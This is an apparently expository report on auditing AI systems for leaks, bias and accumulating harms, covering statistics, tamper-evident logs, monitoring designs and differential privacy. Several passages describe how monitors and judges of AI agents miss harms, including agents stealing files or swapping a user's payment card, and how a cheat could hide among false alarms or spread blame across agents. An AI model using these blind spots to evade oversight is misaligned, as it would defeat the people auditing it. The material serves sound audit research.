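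With a real second run, the average rose to 65.8%, and with an explicit rule for comparing the two runs it reached 90%. The pattern also held for traces from a real flaw in a production server, where monitors scored near chance with one trace and above 90% when given a second run and the rule. It held less well for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The average for sycophancy with two runs and the rule was 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

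Leaks are easier to detect with more runs. Suppose the other customer's data is drawn at random from four values for each run. A leak goes unnoticed only if all k runs show the same value, which has probability 4^(1−k). This is 25% for two runs and less than 2% for four. Monitors told to compare only the stated value scored 88.4% with two runs, 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight, close to what the formula predicts.

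A small number of runs is enough here because the leak is large, with the stated address changing completely when the other customer's data changes. If changing the data moved the probability of some answer by only half a percentage point, the 1/ε² rule would apply and the monitor would need tens of thousands of runs. Rerunning makes a hidden dependence testable, but it doesn't provide a certificate when the effect is small.

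The monitor's detection rate also depends on what it compares. Xu tested leaks that could appear either in the requested value or in a detail mentioned in passing. Comparing just the requested value caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but only 1.4% of leaks in the passing detail. Comparing everything caught 90.4% of leaks in the passing detail, but it also blocked 75.7% of clean traffic, because harmless details vary between runs too.

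Longer replies make this worse. Suppose a reply contains 20 details, each equally likely to carry the leak and each with a 20% chance of changing harmlessly between runs. If a monitor blocks whenever any detail it compares differs, its best balanced accuracy under Xu's formula is about 54%, reached by comparing four or five details. With 40 details in the reply, the best is about 52%. Comparing meanings instead of exact wording helps because it reduces the harmless variation.

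### Why a flipped decision is usually not a certificate

Auditors use the same method to look for discrimination. They submit an application twice, changing one detail, and compare the decisions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this for hiring, lending and university admissions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. In one test, they changed a sentence about the applicant's religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved the version with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 decisions. In most cases where the decision changed, the model didn't mention religion as a reason. In one pair, it called the debt too high in the first reply and said good credit outweighed the same debt in the second. A reviewer reading either reply alone would have found an ordinary explanation.

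This pair can be a certificate if the rule is that religion must never change a decision and the auditor can replay the model's random choices exactly. Without exact replay, the second decision might have differed even if the application had stayed the same. If the rule is instead that the model must not favour one group overall, a single pair isn't enough even with exact replay, because other pairs may flip the other way. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore count the flips in each direction and test whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain.

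They also had to guard against false alarms, because they tested many possible biases at once. An auditor who tests 20 harmless details, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, should expect one false alarm. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the 5% threshold by the number of details tested and required stronger evidence at early checks so that repeated checks wouldn't raise the risk.

### A half-point gap across 200 lenders

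The lending model shows how much data it takes to detect a small gap. Suppose 200 lenders use it, and each decides on 500 men and 500 women a year. At each lender, the model refuses on average 50 men and 52 or 53 women. Chance typically moves the difference between these counts by about ten, so one lender's annual counts are not enough to detect a gap of two or three.

Each lender runs a test at the 5% level, so the test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when there is no real gap. Its power, the chance of raising an alarm when the gap is real, is only about 6% here. The 200 lenders would raise about 12 alarms, compared with 10 if the model were fair, and two or three of the 12 would wrongly suggest that the model disadvantages men. A regulator who saw only the alarms would have no reason to suspect a real gap.

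Dividing the 5% threshold by 200 would remove most of the false alarms but make the gap even harder to find. The chance of at least one alarm would be about 7% for a model with the gap, compared with 5% for a fair model.

Pooling the records makes the gap easier to detect. Among 100,000 men and 100,000 women, the model refuses about 10,000 men and 10,500 women. Chance typically moves the difference by about 136, so a single test on the pooled data detects a gap of 500 about 96% of the time.

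*Statistical primer*, a guide to calculating sample sizes, gives an approximate formula for the number of cases n needed in each group:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate and the 0.842 to 80% power. For refusal rates of 10% and 10.5%, the formula gives about 58,000 cases per group. A single lender with 500 applicants of each sex a year would need more than a century to collect that many.

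The alarms are so uninformative partly because each lender reduces its data to a yes or a no. Medical researchers call this mistake vote counting. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call counting significant results unacceptable and cite a proof that its power can tend to zero as the number of small studies grows. They accept counting the directions of the differences, whether significant or not. About 117 of the 200 lenders would refuse more women than men, about 75 would refuse fewer, and the rest would tie. A test on those counts would detect the gap a little over 80% of the time but wouldn't measure its size.

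The 96% figure rests on three assumptions, one of which is that the gap is the same at every lender. If the model disadvantaged women at half the lenders and men at the other half, the pooled gap could be zero. If the whole gap came from 20 lenders where the model refused 15% of women, the pooled figures would be the same, but separate tests would work much better, because the test at each of those 20 lenders would have about a 67% chance of raising an alarm.

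The calculation also treats the cases as independent. If the same 1,000 people applied to all 200 lenders and the model gave each person the same answer every time, the 200,000 records would contain no more information about the model than one lender's 1,000.

Finally, the lenders have to know which applicants are men and which are women. If they mislabelled 20% of each group, the measured gap would shrink from 0.5 to 0.3 percentage points, and the power of the pooled test would fall from 96% to about 60%. Even a correct finding shows only that refusal rates differ, and to attribute the difference to the model, an auditor also has to establish that the men and women were equally qualified.

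### When an audit finds nothing

Clean results from small samples are also hard to interpret, because the test may be unable to detect a real disparity. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be before its test can find a disparity. If a system refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least six members of a group of ten before the test finds a disadvantage. If it refuses 90% overall, the test can't find a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35 people, even if the system refuses all of them. In simulations with small samples, the method in *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) rarely confirmed a real difference in error rates of 5 to 15 percentage points.

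*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends that auditors decide in advance what effect size matters and how many samples they need to detect it. If an audit with too few samples finds nothing, auditors should report it as underpowered rather than clean.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests contained applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a difference between racial groups after correction for multiple testing. For shortlisting job applicants, the estimated gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2. So even this audit can't rule out a disadvantage of nearly half a percentage point, about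 the size of the gap in the lending example.

At this scale, flaws in an audit can be as large as the effect being measured. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking tests, being listed first mattered about as much as any racial difference they measured. One of their checks seemed to show a large disadvantage for Black applicants, but the disadvantage disappeared when they noticed that the groups had been paired with different applications. More data would have made the wrong answer look more certain without correcting the mistake.

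A finding of no harm in one version of a system may not hold for another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no racial or sex disparity that survived correction across 24 model configurations, but the configurations differed in other ways. It recommends auditing each configuration in use separately and stating the smallest effect each audit could have detected. This advice is hard to combine with pooling. Separate audits avoid mixing systems that behave differently, but each has less data, so all of them may miss a half-point gap.

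### An error rate and no named victim

Defenders of certificates object that a statistical finding doesn't identify the victims. In the lending example, women receive about 500 more refusals than they would from a fair model, but nobody can say which of the 10,500 refused women would otherwise have got a loan. The chance that any one of them is a victim could also be higher than the 5% or so that these figures suggest, because the 500 is a net figure. The model might have refused 1,500 women whom a fair model would have accepted, and accepted 1,000 whom a fair model would have refused. The totals would be the same, but 14% of the refused women would be victims. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* discusses the same error in medicine, and calls it a common fallacy to treat the excess rate in a group as the probability that an exposure caused one person's illness.

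The finding can also be wrong by chance. About one fair lender in 20 will fail a test at the 5% level. Any lender that fails can therefore blame bad luck, which a company whose chatbot has printed a card number can't do.

Part of the reply is that auditors can choose the false-alarm rate and collect more data to make up for the power lost by lowering it. If the pooled test allowed only one false alarm in 1,000, its power would fall from 96% to about 65%, but doubling the number of cases would raise it to about 97%. Schemes built on certificates also make errors, as the false positives in Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme showed.

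Refusing to act on statistics also does people an injustice. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, makes this argument about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Many had been exposed by several negligent employers, and no evidence could show whose asbestos had caused the disease. A rule against relying on statistics alone would have left all of them without compensation. British courts instead held employers liable if they had materially increased the risk.

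In the lending case, unlike the asbestos cases, it is clear which model caused the harm but not which women it harmed. Ross's argument therefore supports acting on the finding more directly than it supports compensating any particular woman. But even without identifying the women who were treated unfairly, the lenders can correct the model and reconsider all 10,500 refused applications, which include theirs.

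## The view that better logs and instrumentation close the gap

In the lending example, auditors needed statistics partly because 200 companies each held a piece of the record. Some designers of AI infrastructure would start by improving the records. If software recorded every run of a system, and nobody could alter the record unnoticed, an auditor could count all the refusals instead of estimating a rate from some of them. Where ordinary use leaves no evidence, engineers could add instrumentation to create it, for example by planting artificial records and watching for them to reappear.

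### Counting instead of estimating

Suppose a complete record of last year's decisions shows that the model refused 10,500 of 100,000 women and 10,000 of 100,000 men. The difference of 500 is a fact about those decisions, with no margin of error, and anyone with the record can recalculate it. The record therefore meets the standard set by defenders of certificates, who want evidence that a stranger can check without trusting the accuser. It is much longer than a transcript, but a computer can count 200,000 entries in under a second.

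In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya comes close to stating this view in general terms. The draft proposes a monitoring system for a treaty between rival states such as the United States and China. Its evidence would identify every forward pass, the calculation a model performs to produce its next token. Cankaya suggests that inspectors could "in principle" screen this evidence for any governance objective, and asks readers whether this attempts too much. Inspectors could learn little from coarse totals, such as the amount of computing a country used for training, about whether it was complying with a rule against covert influence campaigns.

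Complete records also let inspectors ask new questions about old events. Cankaya points out that someone who cheats would have to anticipate what future software might notice. Later analysis can also find harms that nobody was looking for at the time. An official who first thinks in 2028 of comparing error rates for second-language writers could still run the comparison on the answers from 2026.

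The idea has wider backing in the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on AI agents makes auditability one of ten principles, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. According to the report, regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. The report focuses more on incidents than on disparities, but the same records could be used for both.

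In *SoK*, a survey of logging technologies, Hicks (2023) explains why outsiders need such records. The people a system harms have the strongest reason to prove a fault, but its operator holds the evidence. Hicks gives the example of Horizon, the accounting software behind a series of wrongful prosecutions of British sub-postmasters. Hicks also notes that a single event often doesn't reveal why a system failed, so people in a dispute may also need aggregate evidence such as error rates.

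### How a log becomes hard to alter

Tamper-evident logs depend on hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short string (the fingerprint in Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme). Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and for a good hash function, nobody knows how to find two files with the same string.

A hash chain links the entries of a log. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, writes the rule as

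ℓⱼ = H(ℓⱼ₋₁ ‖ eⱼ),

where eⱼ is the entry in position j, H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and ℓ₀ is a string of zeros. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. If a lender changes decision 400 from "refused" to "approved", hash 400 changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who kept the original final hash will notice the mismatch.

Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, timed a small software library that records AI-assisted decisions in a chain. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the check flagged every change. The mathematics already guaranteed that such changes would be detected, so the trials confirm only that the software works as designed.

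A hash chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log from rewriting it. The lender could change decision 400 and recompute all the later hashes in seconds, leaving a new chain that passes every check. The remedy is external anchoring, in which the lender sends its latest hash each night to a regulator or an independent timestamping service. After that, the lender can't rewrite earlier entries without contradicting a hash that somebody else holds. Nakrani leaves this step to future work.

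The lender might still keep two logs and send the regulator a hash from one while showing applicants the other. Hicks describes the usual defence, in which the people who rely on a log compare the signed hashes they have received. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, relies on such checks.

A Merkle tree lets a person check one entry in a log without seeing the others. The lender's software hashes each of 200,000 decisions, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that the log contains a particular woman's refusal, the lender sends her the neighbouring hash at each level, about 18 in all. These hashes reveal nothing readable about any other applicant. She combines them with the hash of her own record and checks whether the result matches the published root.

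Some trees can also prove totals. Hicks describes a design in which each node contains a sealed sum of the values below it, and anyone can check that the sums add up without opening the seals. If every refused woman's entry has the value 1 and all other entries have the value 0, the root proves the number of refused women. This largely solves the problem of needing the whole log to verify an average. The entries still have to be true, but applicants can help check them. If the lender falsified 100 refusals and a random 5% of applicants looked up their own entries, the chance that none of them would find a false one is about 0.6%.

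An applicant who finds a false entry needs proof of what really happened. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) studies signed receipts that could provide it. The system gives its user a receipt for each decision, and the user can later demand the matching entry. If the system issues the receipt before the entry reaches permanent storage, a crash can erase the entry, but waiting until the entry is stored makes every request take longer.

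Each receipt from Beshane's prototype records whether the entry had reached storage. On a laptop-class processor with four parallel workers, a request took about 0.14 milliseconds when the prototype didn't wait for storage and about 16 milliseconds when it did. Users of a language model would hardly notice the delay, but waiting cut throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. A receipt shows that someone with the right key signed a statement about a decision, but not that the model ran or that the policy software worked correctly.

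### When the suspect keeps the record

All of these methods protect a record after somebody has made it. Nakrani assumes that the software records events faithfully, and Hicks writes that when the cryptography is sound, the remaining threat is a malicious operator who controls what reaches the log. If a lender's staff talk some women out of applying, those women never appear in the log. If the lender enters the wrong sex for some applicants, the chain preserves the error.

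In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) build their design around the problem that "the record is produced by the suspects". They place recording software, called witnesses, at five points agents must pass through to act: calling a model, using a tool, sending a message to another agent, writing to memory and delegating a task. The agents can't control the witnesses. Each witness numbers its entries, so if entry 57 follows entry 55, investigators know that something is missing. A hash chain alone doesn't reveal that an event was never recorded.

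The numbering works only for channels that have a witness. Sardianos and colleagues therefore require the company to publish, before the system starts, a list of the channels it records and the ones it knows it doesn't record. A court can then distinguish evidence the company never collected from evidence that has gone missing. They propose an architecture but haven't measured how well it works or what it costs.

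*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to take the choice of what to record away from the company. Devices called network taps would sit on a data centre's cables and hash everything that crosses them. Neither side has to trust the taps, because processors belonging to both sides check each other's hashes. Only the hashes leave the building, and the company keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the company must supply the matching data to a sealed-off group of computers. These rerun the claimed computation and release only a verdict in a format agreed in advance. A company that can't produce matching data fails the inspection.

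This is stronger than a log the company writes for itself, but a tap can't record runs on undeclared computers or facts that never crossed the cable. If the lender's model receives no information about sex, the traffic contains none, and an inspector would have to match the decisions with another source before counting refusals by sex.

Hashes also can't replace the data behind them, because they prove that a document hasn't changed but can't be used to calculate an error rate. Sardianos and colleagues suggest keeping hashes for years because they take little space, but companies may delete the contents much sooner. European law sets a minimum of six months. After a gradual change over two years, the record could therefore contain an intact chain of hashes but only the last six months of answers.

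### What happened, what tends to happen, and what caused it

Even a complete and accurate record is direct evidence only of what happened in the recorded cases. People usually also want to know what the system tends to do and what it caused.

Some claims about what happened require judgment as well as counting. The lending log contains a clear outcome for each application. The benefits office's log contains questions and answers, but somebody has to judge which answers were wrong and which people were writing in their second language. If graders misread unusual phrasing and mark some correct answers as wrong, they can create a disparity in the results even though the log is intact.

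A claim about what a system tends to do needs enough cases as well as accurate records, and sealing a log doesn't add cases. Suppose one lender's model refused 50 of 500 men and 53 of 500 women. An auditor can be sure from a sealed log that the model refused three more women than men. But a gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the auditor learns almost nothing about whether the model would treat the next thousand applicants equally.

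Random inspection has the same limit. Cankaya gives the chance of finding at least one violation in n checks as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of runs that contain one. With 3,000 checks, an inspector has a 95% chance of catching a violation that occurs in one run out of 1,000, however many runs the data centre performs. The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every violation in the runs checked. An inspector can recognise an unauthorised model or a printed card number in a single run, but not an unfair refusal. To detect the half-point gap, the inspector would still need tens of thousands of decisions for each sex. The taps would have captured those decisions, so Cankaya's "in principle" claim still holds, but the inspector would be running a statistical study instead of a spot check.

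Claims about causes require a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Sardianos and colleagues set rules for which claims a given kind of evidence can support. A sealed and complete record from one witness supports only a description of what was recorded. To claim that an agent caused a harm, investigators must also replay the events without that agent's action and find that the harm usually does not occur. To name a responsible organisation, they need matching records from independent witnesses in separate organisations.

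Replaying events without one agent at a time can miss a harm that several agents caused together. Suppose either of two agents would have leaked a file if the other hadn't. Removing one changes nothing, so each seems harmless. Sardianos and colleagues warn that someone could arrange this deliberately, and they propose a measure to expose it:

ρ = [v(A) − Σ v({a})] / v(A)

Here v(A) is the reduction in the probability of harm when investigators remove all the agents, and v({a}) is the reduction when they remove only agent a. For the two leaking agents, v(A) is 1 and each v({a}) is 0, so ρ is 1, meaning the harm came from the combination. If both agents had been necessary for the leak, removing either would have prevented it, and ρ would be −1. Nobody has yet tested the measure on real incidents, and it applies to one incident at a time.

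In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) tested a related method in which agents sign every message and cite the earlier messages they acted on. After an accident, the software looks for the smallest set of messages whose removal would have prevented it, then replays the events to confirm the result. If two commands were each enough to injure a worker, both must be removed to prevent the injury, so each gets a responsibility score of one half. Missing messages widen the range of possible scores, so destroying evidence can't fully clear an agent.

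In tests on groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, Audita's error in assigning responsibility was about 0.17, compared with 0.59 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. The comparison favours Audita, because Du and Chen defined the correct answers using the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses. The result was clearer in 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita assigned no blame, while language models acting as judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

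Du and Chen also prove that when agents can follow every rule and still make honest mistakes, no standard that relies only on the record can both clear every agent that followed the rules and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. This limit matters for slow distributional harms. The benefits office's chatbot, for example, may give 6,000 extra wrong answers a year without breaking a rule in any of them. Audita can investigate any outcome that software can check in the recorded data, including a disparity in error rates, but only after somebody suspects the disparity and defines it.

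If the office has kept the old version of the chatbot, engineers can run the old and new versions on the same questions to see whether the updates caused the rise in its error rate. They can't learn from the log how the wrong answers affected people's lives. Measuring that would require a comparison with people who didn't use the chatbot, such as a holdout group.

### Planting data to create evidence

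Canaries create new evidence rather than preserving existing evidence, as logs do. In Feng and Stiller's experiments, canaries were invented secrets that made a leak easy to recognise. Canaries can also reveal that someone has used data without permission, even if no output repeats the data.

Suppose a publisher wants to know whether a developer is training models on its articles. The publisher writes 1,000 nonsense sentences of the same kind, picks one at random to plant in its articles, and keeps the other 999 secret. When the developer releases a model, the publisher measures the probability the model assigns to each sentence. If the developer never used the articles, the planted sentence has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first, because it was picked at random. If it does rank first, the publisher has evidence that the developer trained on the articles, with a known false-alarm rate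 of 0.1%.

The 999 unused sentences provide the comparison, so the publisher doesn't need to know how a model that wasn't trained on its text would behave, which is often the hardest thing for an auditor to find out. To show that it didn't choose the planted sentence afterwards, the publisher can give a regulator a hash of the whole list and its choice before the developer collects the data. Researchers call such planted text a copyright trap when it protects an author's work, and a data watermark when the marks run through a whole dataset.

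Models memorise repeated text better than text they have seen once, so a single planted sentence may have no measurable effect. Repeating the sentence makes it easier for the developer to find and remove. The publisher also needs access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. If the planted sentence ranks 300th, the developer may not have used the articles, or the model may not have memorised the sentence.

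Canaries can also test for a diffuse privacy leak, such as the one in the payroll assistant that adds a random error of about 10,000 to each total. An auditor adds one fictitious employee to each of ten teams and flips a coin to set each salary at 40,000 or 60,000. A tester who doesn't know how the coins landed asks for each team's total 20 times with the new employee and 20 times without, then guesses the salary from the difference between the two averages. If the answers reveal nothing about individuals, the tester has a one in 1,024 chance of guessing all ten correctly. With this assistant the chance is about 99%, even though no single answer discloses a salary.

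This test proves that the assistant can leak salaries, but it doesn't show whether anyone has used the assistant to learn Ann's. A company can still run the test before anyone learns a salary this way.

For slow distributional harms, the nearest equivalent is a fixed set of test questions. The benefits office could write each question twice, once as a native speaker would and once as a second-language writer would, and submit both versions after every update. It would know the right answers and which version it had sent, so it wouldn't have to grade real conversations or guess who was writing. It would need roughly 900 questions in each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 7%. The results would apply to real users only as far as the test questions resemble theirs, and the test could detect this harm only if the office had thought to include second-language writers.

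### Reading the record and inspecting the result

Instrumentation can capture what a system has changed as well as the actions it took. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared these two kinds of evidence in test environments where AI agents had caused harms such as stealing files or payment details. One language model judged each episode from the record of the agent's actions and its final message. Another used the same definition of harm but never saw the record, and could instead inspect the files and settings the agent had left behind.

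| Test environment | Harms | Both judges caught it | Only the inspecting judge | Only the record judge | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Files on a computer | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Web browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| General computer use | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The judges missed different harms. When an agent saved a decoy payment card in place of the user's own, the record described this as saving a card, but the browser's stored data showed the substitution. In another case, an agent deleted documents. The inspecting judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, but the record contained the deletion command. Flagging an episode when either judge reported harm caught 86% of the harms, compared with 60% for the record alone and 78% for inspection alone.

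Some of the record judge's misses had causes other than gaps in the record. It missed 31 harms in the file and browser tests, and in 27 of those cases its explanation included a reason such as the agent having permission or following instructions. In a small experiment, Setia and colleagues kept the agent's action the same but added a statement to the task that the action was authorised. The record judge's catches fell from four to one out of six, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. The inspecting judge caught all six with and without the statement.

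Giving one judge both the record and the inspection tools didn't solve the problem. In the general computer-use tests, the judge with both did less checking of its own, making about 13 tool calls per episode, compared with 24 for the judge that had only the tools.

These results weaken the claim that a complete log is enough, since the record judge missed 51 of 127 harms. The harms were also easier to find than accumulating ones, because each took place within a single episode. Neither judge had to compare episodes, as a reviewer would to notice a small shift in refusals.

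### Too many false alarms

More instruments also raise more false alarms. On the 86 harmless episodes in the general computer-use tests, the record judge alone raised six false alarms, and the two judges together raised 15. Suppose a company used both judges on 100,000 episodes, of which 100 were harmful. At the rates in those tests, it would get about 77 correct flags and 17,400 false ones. Staff who investigated the flags would find more than 200 harmless episodes for every harmful one, and might soon stop looking carefully.

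Cankaya points out that inspectors can't tell from a failed check whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the inspection software. If a company knows that inspectors usually dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, it can cheat with less fear of being caught. But inspectors who treat every anomaly as a violation would quickly destroy the agreement. Sardianos and colleagues have a similar worry about their own alarms, because companies often run interchangeable agents for reliability, and this looks like an attempt to spread blame. A badly set threshold would produce either more alarms than staff could handle or none at all.

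Cankaya replies that both sides should test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and agree on steps of further disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. The draft doesn't specify those steps. Cankaya also argues that a party cheating in secret has to succeed every time, because inspectors need to catch it only once. That argument is weaker when a single flag proves little, because inspectors may flag real cheating and be unable to tell it from a false alarm.

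Setia and colleagues suggest sending cases to a human when the two judges disagree. In their general computer-use tests, the judges agreed on 84% of episodes and were wrong about 15% of those. If the company accepted every verdict, the error rate would be 20%. Human reviewers would see the more doubtful cases, but many errors would remain among the cases where the judges agree.

Overseers who can't investigate every flag may still detect repeated harm by counting flags over many runs. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs, so that 10,000 runs normally produce about 200 flags, give or take 14. If a cheat adds 20 harmful runs and all are flagged, the increase will probably go unnoticed. If the cheat does this in every batch of 10,000, a million runs will produce about 22,000 flags instead of 20,000, and chance typically moves that total by only 140. The excess is then unmistakable,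 though the overseers still won't know which 2,000 of the flagged runs were harmful. This method requires them to know the normal rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point, and it fails if that rate has drifted as customers changed how they use the system.

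## Whether privacy leaks that build up can be proved, or only capped

Long before chatbots, privacy researchers studied accumulating leaks in databases that answer questions about groups while keeping individual records secret. A hospital might tell researchers how many patients in a group have HIV, but not whether a particular patient does. Each count is harmless by itself, but a thousand of them together may reveal whether a particular patient has HIV. Mathematicians have worked out how much such answers reveal together, so these databases are a good test of whether an auditor can prove an accumulating leak, only estimate it, or must rely on a limit set in advance.

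### Rebuilding a database from noisy answers

Dinur and Nissim analysed this problem in 2003 for a database that holds one bit for each of n people, for example 1 for a patient with HIV and 0 for a patient without. A user can choose any group and ask how many of its members have a 1, and the database adds an error of at most E to the true count. An attacker with enough answers can rebuild almost the whole database, according to the summary of their results in *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020).

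In the simplest attack, the attacker asks about every possible group, then looks for any list of n bits that fits all the answers to within E. One of these groups is the people who have a 1 in the real database and a 0 in the attacker's list. Its true count is its full size and its count in the list is zero. Both are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning limits the opposite mistakes to 2E, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 patients and errors of up to 10, the list is right about at least 960.

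Nobody could ask 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions, but Dinur and Nissim also proved that a manageable number is enough when the error is much smaller than √n. For 10,000 patients, √n is 100, so errors of two or three patients give little protection. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) simulated an attack of this kind on 100 records. The attack's average accuracy passed 95% after 1,150 questions and 99% after 2,050.

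*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions that the theory doesn't mean an attacker can uniquely reconstruct every database. The theory assumes yes-or-no records, strictly bounded errors and a user who can ask about any group.

A complete log of the questions and answers lets anyone repeat the attack, so good logging captures this kind of leak. But the evidence is more than a thousand entries long, and it doesn't prove anything about a particular patient. At 95% accuracy, about five of the 100 reconstructed records are wrong, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. An auditor who holds the real database can compare it with the reconstruction and show that the system leaks.

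The results also suggest that a publisher can prevent the leak by adding more noise as it releases more counts, or by fixing the number of counts in advance and setting the noise to match that number.

### When a set of answers already gives someone away

Some databases give exact answers but refuse dangerous questions. Deciding which questions to refuse is called query auditing. In the lecture slides *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov asks whether a new answer, combined with all the earlier ones, reveals something forbidden. An auditor can check this before each answer or review the log afterwards to detect past breaches.

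Suppose a database gives three counts of people with a medical condition: exactly one of Bea and Carl has it, exactly one of Carl and Dina, and exactly one of Bea, Dina and Ed. No single count identifies anybody. But if Carl didn't have the condition, Bea and Dina both would, which contradicts the third count. So the three counts together reveal that Carl and Ed have the condition and Bea and Dina don't.

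An auditor can check all 16 possibilities for four people, but for 100 people there are about 10³⁰. Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that deciding whether such counts reveal someone's value is co-NP-complete, like certifying that a language model never leaks. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) extended the analysis to other kinds of statistical question. They identified those that can be audited quickly and proved that, if a conjecture about a related family of problems is true, auditing all the rest is co-NP-complete.

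This result reverses which side usually has a short proof. When a chatbot prints a card number, the accuser has a short proof of the leak, while a company whose model doesn't leak generally has no short proof of that. Here the company can briefly show that the answers don't reveal whether Carl has the condition, by producing two imaginary databases that fit every answer, one in which he has it and one in which he doesn't. To prove that the answers reveal he has it, the accuser has to rule out every database in which he doesn't, and in general there is no short way to do that.

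Salaries are easier to check because they can take almost any value. Ordinary algebra quickly shows whether a set of exact totals determines someone's pay. If it does, the proof is a short calculation, like the subtraction that exposed Ann's salary. The yes-or-no result also concerns the worst case, and software may be able to check many real logs quickly.

Refusing a dangerous question can itself reveal the secret. Suppose a user learns that the highest salary among Bea, Carl and Dina is 90,000, and then asks for the highest among Bea and Carl. If the answer is below 90,000, it reveals that Dina earns 90,000, so the auditor refuses. But the auditor would have answered if the figure had been 90,000, so the user can infer Dina's salary from the refusal. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed in 2005 that the auditor decide whether to refuse using only what the user already knows. This closes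 the leak, but the auditor must then refuse some questions whose true answers would have been harmless.

### How privacy losses add up

Differential privacy avoids the question of whether a set of answers has given someone away. Instead, it limits how much the answers can depend on any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. A system M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outputs E,

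P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E).

When ε is small, each output is almost as likely with Bea's record in the database as without it, so an observer can't learn much about her from the output.

Programmers usually achieve this by adding random noise. One person can change a count by at most 1, so noise from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve, gives ε-differential privacy if its scale is 1/ε (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*). For ε = 0.1, a typical error is about 10.

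Privacy losses from separate answers add up. If the noise in two answers is independent, the probability of seeing both is the product of their probabilities. Replacing D with D′ changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it changes the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). By this simple rule, 100 answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10.

That total assumes the worst about every answer. In practice, some answers will suggest that Bea is in the data and others that she isn't, so their evidence partly cancels. The advanced composition rule takes advantage of this, in return for a small allowance δ for unlucky cases. For k answers, the total is

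ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is about 5.26 and the second about 1.05, for a total of about 6.31.

The table shows what an observer could learn at each of these totals. The last column uses an inequality from *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) for attacks that try to tell whether a database contains someone's record. An attack's detection rate is at most e^ε times its false alarm rate, plus δ.

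| Total ε | Largest change in the observer's odds | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest detection rate with 0.1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 0.27% |
| 6.3 | about 545 times | 99.8% | about 54% |
| 10 | about 22,000 times | 99.995% | No limit |

The advanced rule therefore improves the guarantee for 100 answers, but a total of 6.3 still allows an observer to become almost certain.

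These figures are upper bounds. If the system gives the same count 100 times, with fresh Laplace noise each time, an observer who uses the answers optimally will guess correctly whether Bea is included about 69% of the time. The observer can be nearly certain only when rare combinations of noise occur. A high total ε shows that the system's privacy guarantee is weak, but not that anyone has learned anything about Bea.

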